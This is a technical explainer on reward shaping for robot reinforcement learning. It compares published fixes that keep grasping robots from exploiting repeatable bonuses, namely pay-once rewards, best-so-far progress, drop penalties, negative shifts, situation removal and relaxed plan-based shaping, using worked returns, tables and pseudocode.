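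An agent with memory can keep track of some of what it has already done. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents to hide objects from each other in simulated homes. While an agent explores, one of its rewards is zero unless it has just opened an object or entered a location for the first time. That reward is at most 0.2 and depends on how promising the new spot looks as a hiding place. Reopening the same drawer therefore earns nothing from this term, and the agent also loses 0.01 at every step. For memory, the agent has a recurrent network and a map of the places it has visited. The reward still encourages it to open everything once, which is useful for exploration.

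For a gripper, the main drawback is that after an accidental drop, no bonus remains to guide the robot back to the cube. A stage counter that cannot move back causes a similar problem. An and colleagues used a seven-stage counter that mostly moves forward. If something knocked the box far away late in the task, the counter could not return to the first stage, and the policy could fail to recover. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first without access to the counter. This policy estimates the stage from its observations, so it can start again after the box is knocked away.

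### Paying only for a new best

For distances and heights, the equivalent of paying once is to reward only progress beyond the best value so far:

```
reward += w * max(best_distance - distance, 0)
best_distance = min(best_distance, distance)
```

The total cannot exceed w times the starting distance. Under this rule, the circling bicycle would have earned reward only once, for its closest approach to the goal, and nothing for later laps.

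*Harmonic Mobile Manipulation* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule for a wheeled robot that opens doors and fridges and wipes tables. The weight for approaching the target is 2 per metre, so a robot that starts 3 m away can earn at most 6 for the approach. It receives another 2 on arrival, and the approach reward then stops. A second term rewards the hand's approach to the handle in the same way, with a weight that rises from about 0.016 per centimetre at half a metre away to 0.2 at the handle.

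Their reward for opening a door works differently. It is 80 times the change in how far open the door is, so the robot loses reward if the door swings shut. The robot also gets a bonus of 2 for grasping the handle. If the program gives that bonus at every grasp, the robot could still earn reward by repeatedly releasing and grasping the handle. The trained robot succeeded in 47 percent of simulated episodes on average. The experiments compared controllers, cameras and networks rather than rewards, so they don't show what the best-so-far rule contributed.

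A record can also reward the wrong event. If the robot throws the cube a metre into the air, it collects the whole lift reward at once and earns nothing for lifting the cube properly afterwards. Counting height only during a grasp, as *GOTT* does, prevents this. Drops are harder to handle. If the robot carries the cube almost to the tray and drops it, it earns nothing for bringing the cube back to that point. Resetting the record after each drop would restore this reward, but the robot could then earn it repeatedly by dropping the cube on purpose.

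### Charging for the drop

Ending the episode on a drop makes the robot forfeit all its future reward. A milder rule is to take back only the bonus. If the robot earns b for a grasp and releases the cube m steps later, a charge p cancels the bonus when

b − γᵐp = 0, so p = b/γᵐ.

The release penalty must grow with the holding time because the learner discounts later penalties more. The table compares this growing penalty with fixed penalties for b = 1. The last two columns show how much of the bonus remains after the release.

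| Steps held (m) | Exact charge | Left over with a fixed charge of 1 | Left over with a fixed charge of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

A fixed penalty for letting go of the cube, equal to the grasp bonus, gives the same rewards as the shortcut Φ(next) − Φ(current), where Φ is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. It can therefore also lead to loitering.

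If the penalty for losing the cube is larger than needed to cancel the grasp bonus, it can discourage grasping altogether. Suppose a robot early in training loses the cube ten steps after the grasp in nine attempts out of ten. With a penalty of 2, each grasp is worth −0.63 on average, not counting any successes, so the robot learns not to grasp the cube. With a penalty that exactly cancels the bonus, a grasp is still worth 0.10.

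Even the exact charge discourages useful regrasps, because a robot that never lets go keeps the bonus. In the earlier example, the robot's current grip leads to success 60 percent of the time. If failed placements carry no charge, a regrasp just after the first grasp is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 68 percent. After 50 steps of holding, that threshold rises to 76 percent. The policy also needs the holding time as an input, and the program has to exempt the release over the tray so that successful placements don't incur the charge.

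Published penalties tend to be simpler, like the fixed one in Mataric's foraging experiments. *MAT* (2019), which trains a multi-fingered hand to grasp by touch, gives a reward of 1 for a successful pick-up and subtracts 0.05 when the hand reopens before any finger has closed beyond 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). *MAT* has no grasp bonus to cancel, and the penalty only discourages the hand from reopening too often. Once a finger has closed further, the hand can reopen without penalty to correct a poor grip.

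### Shifting every reward below zero

At each step, Breyer and colleagues subtract a penalty equal to the largest intermediate reward a step can earn. If the hand can rise by its full 1 cm in a step, that reward is 1 for holding an object plus 10 for lifting it, so the penalty is 11. Lifting at full speed then earns 0 per step, holding an object still earns −10, and moving with an empty gripper earns −11. Success earns 10 and ends the episode.

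No loop can now have a positive total, but subtracting the same amount from every step cannot change which of two equally long plans has the higher total. If the robot closes its fingers on an object, raises it 5 cm, drops it and returns to the table in 12 steps, it earns −76. Holding the object still for 12 steps earns −120, so cycling is still better. Finishing the task is better than both only because it ends the episode, and a robot that hasn't yet discovered how to succeed doesn't have this reason to stop cycling.

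A much smaller penalty is often enough. In the running example, a penalty of 0.016 per step makes finishing better than endless regrasping, and 0.096 per step reduces the gain from the ten-step loop to zero.

The large penalty also makes ending the episode worth far more than the success reward. A robot that finishes at step 60 of 150 receives 10 for the success and avoids 90 steps with an empty gripper, which would have brought penalties of 990 before discounting. As with step penalties and drops, any other early ending, such as a safety stop for collisions, would then reward a struggling robot for failing.

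The shift did not make learning reliable. Breyer and colleagues trained with the shaped reward on the full workspace from the start, and three of five runs failed altogether. They do not attribute those failures to cycling.

### Withholding reward when progress reverses

The clearest sign of a grasp cycle on an arm comes from a stacking experiment by Hundt and colleagues, an exception to the lack of evidence from arms noted earlier. The 2020 journal version of *Good Robot!* describes a simulated run with the baseline reward in which the arm often grasped the same object and put it down at the same spot repeatedly. The arm succeeded in 99 percent of its grasps but completed none of its trials, even after manual resets of the scene. Hundt and colleagues did not count the cycles or retrain the arm without the repeated reward, but that reward favours this behaviour.

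Situation removal gives zero reward and triggers a reset whenever progress falls. Progress is the height of the stack or the length of the row as a fraction of the goal. The paper compares this remedy to training a dog by taking it away from a temptation without giving it a treat. The table gives the paper's results for stacks and rows combined, without the separate rule that blocks actions certain to fail.

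| Reward | Trials completed | Actions per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, best case | 13% | more than 200 |
| Zero reward and a reset when progress falls | 94% | about 22 |
| The same, multiplied by current progress | 97% | about 20 |

The improvement is large, although each figure comes from only two runs. The reset is important because without it an arm could repeatedly remove the top cube for a reward of 0 and replace it for a reward of 1.

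Situation removal does not affect loops that leave progress unchanged. Suppose three cubes are stacked and the arm is holding the fourth. Putting the cube on the table earns nothing, but the stack stays intact, so there is no reset. The next grasp then earns 1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.65, repeating this forever is worth 1.13, while placing the cube on the stack is worth 1 if the trial ends there. Multiplying rewards by progress reduces the reward for each grasp to 0.75 and the value of the loop to 0.84, so finishing the stack becomes the better choice.

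Rewarding pushes may cause the same problem. The method with progress rewards and blocked actions completed 99 percent of trials when each successful push earned a reward of 0.1, but 27 percent when each earned 1. Repeated pushing for reward would explain the difference, since an arm can keep pushing a loose cube without lowering the stack, but Hundt and colleagues do not report how often the arm pushed.

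### Relaxed shaping

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) describes a form of reward shaping that preserves where the robot ends up but can change how it gets there. The paper defines the final volume as the smallest set of states in which a robot following an optimal policy is certain to remain after some finite time. For the cube task, these would be states with the cube in the tray. A shaped reward is acceptable if its best policy also ends up inside that set.

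Their basic recipe gives 1 on every step in a goal state and at most Δ on any other step, where Δ is less than 1. A robot that stays away from the goal can earn at most Δ/(1 − γ). One that reaches it within t₀ steps and stays there earns at least γᵗ⁰⁻¹/(1 − γ), provided the other rewards are not negative. Going to the goal is therefore better whenever

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1)).

With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this covers goals up to 69 steps away. Grasp cycles can still earn reward under this recipe, even through a re-enterable bonus, but the finished state is worth more. A bonus of 0.5 every ten steps is worth 4.7, while getting the cube to the tray after 20 steps and earning 1 per step from then on is worth 82.

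However, the robot's route can change. Suppose pushing takes 20 steps and earns nothing on the way, while lifting takes 30 steps and earns 0.5 on each step before the last. Pushing is worth 81.8 and lifting 86.5, so the robot lifts, even though pushing is faster. With potential-based shaping, it would still have pushed.

In return, the learner gets a more direct signal. In an example from Schubert and colleagues, an agent has to walk right and grab a flag. It has recorded one walk in each direction but has not grabbed the flag on either. With a plain reward for standing at the flag, the estimated values at the start favour going right. With a potential, they favour neither direction, because the later penalties that make cycles worthless also cancel the reward for reaching the flag.

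Their main robot experiment uses a simulated arm tip that pushes a box across a table and moves at random on 10 percent of steps. A rough hand-made plan supplies the shaping reward, which rises to at most 0.5 as the robot advances along the plan. They trained 40 agents with each kind of reward. Some agents with relaxed shaping succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes, or 45,000 steps. No agent trained with potential-based shaping or without shaping did so within 1,500 episodes.

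The results were similar in two pick-and-place tasks, where the tip had to carry a disk to a target. Some agents with relaxed shaping succeeded after about 300 episodes, and none with the other rewards did. Across all the tasks, only one agent with potential-based shaping learned to succeed consistently, and it did so on an easier pushing task. With PPO, relaxed shaping had only a small advantage in a simple pushing task but a large one in a harder task.

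Part of this gap may come from the potential's scale. Schubert and colleagues multiplied the plan-based function by 50 for pushing, so the potential reached 25, and they used γ = 0.9. The agent therefore received 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 per step while the box rested at the end of the plan, and the potential had to grow by more than 11 percent in a step for the shaping reward to be positive. They compared several shapes of potential and found this one robust, but they did not test the offsets that Müller and Kudenko later recommended.

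The guarantee is also limited in these experiments. At γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5, the worst-case formula covers only goals at most seven steps away, and moving the box one unit along the three-unit table takes ten steps. For longer tasks, Schubert and colleagues prove a looser condition that applies when the robot can always reach a higher reward within a few steps. A plan that leads the wrong way would break that condition, and they acknowledge that such a plan could mislead the robot.

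### Comparing the fixes

| Fix | Does cycling still pay? | New incentive or cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay once per episode | No | Favours grasping where pushing is faster, and gives no help after a drop | Weihs and colleagues |
| Pay only for a new best | No | A throw can use up the reward, and regaining lost ground earns nothing | Yang and colleagues |
| Charge for the drop | Not with the exact charge | Discourages useful regrasps, and too large a charge discourages grasping | *MAT*, with a fixed penalty |
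| Shift rewards below zero | Less than finishing, but possibly more than holding still | Makes any early ending attractive | Breyer and colleagues |
| Zero reward and a reset when progress falls | Only if the cycle leaves progress unchanged | Favours harmless but useless actions | Hundt and colleagues |
| Relaxed shaping | Yes, but less than finishing if γ is high enough | Can favour slower routes | Schubert and colleagues |

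To see two of these fixes in code, take a reward that gives 1 for every grasp, 1 for every lift and 10 for placing the cube:

```
if grasped and not was_grasped: reward += 1
if lifted and not was_lifted:   reward += 1
if placed: reward += 10; end_episode()
```

The first rewrite rewards only a new highest stage. The policy receives `best_stage` as an input.

```
stage = 2 if grasped and lifted else 1 if grasped else 0
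reward = max(stage - best_stage, 0)
best_stage = max(best_stage, stage)
if placed: reward += 10; end_episode()
```

The second way follows Schubert and colleagues' method. The episode has to continue after the robot places the cube, because the finished state's advantage accumulates over many steps.

```
if placed:                 reward = 1.0
elif grasped and lifted:   reward = 0.5
elif grasped:              reward = 0.25
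else:                      reward = 0
```

The next table gives the return from just after the first grasp. The robot lifts the cube at step 5 and can place it at step 20. In the loop, it drops the cube at step 10 and regrasps it at step 15.

| Plan | Original | New highest stage | Relaxed shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 9.13 | 9.13 | 89.4 |
| Loop once, then finish | 9.66 | 7.99 | 80.4 |
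| Loop forever | 12.94 | 0.95 | 25.2 |
| Hold the cube up forever | 0.95 | 0.95 | 48.5 |

Both rewrites make finishing at once the best of these plans, but they differ when placing the cube is risky. Suppose a failed placement loses the cube for good. Under the relaxed reward, a robot that tries to place the cube gives up the 0.5 per step it earns by holding it, so it should keep holding the cube unless placement succeeds more than half the time. Under the new-highest-stage reward, holding the lifted cube earns nothing more, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.
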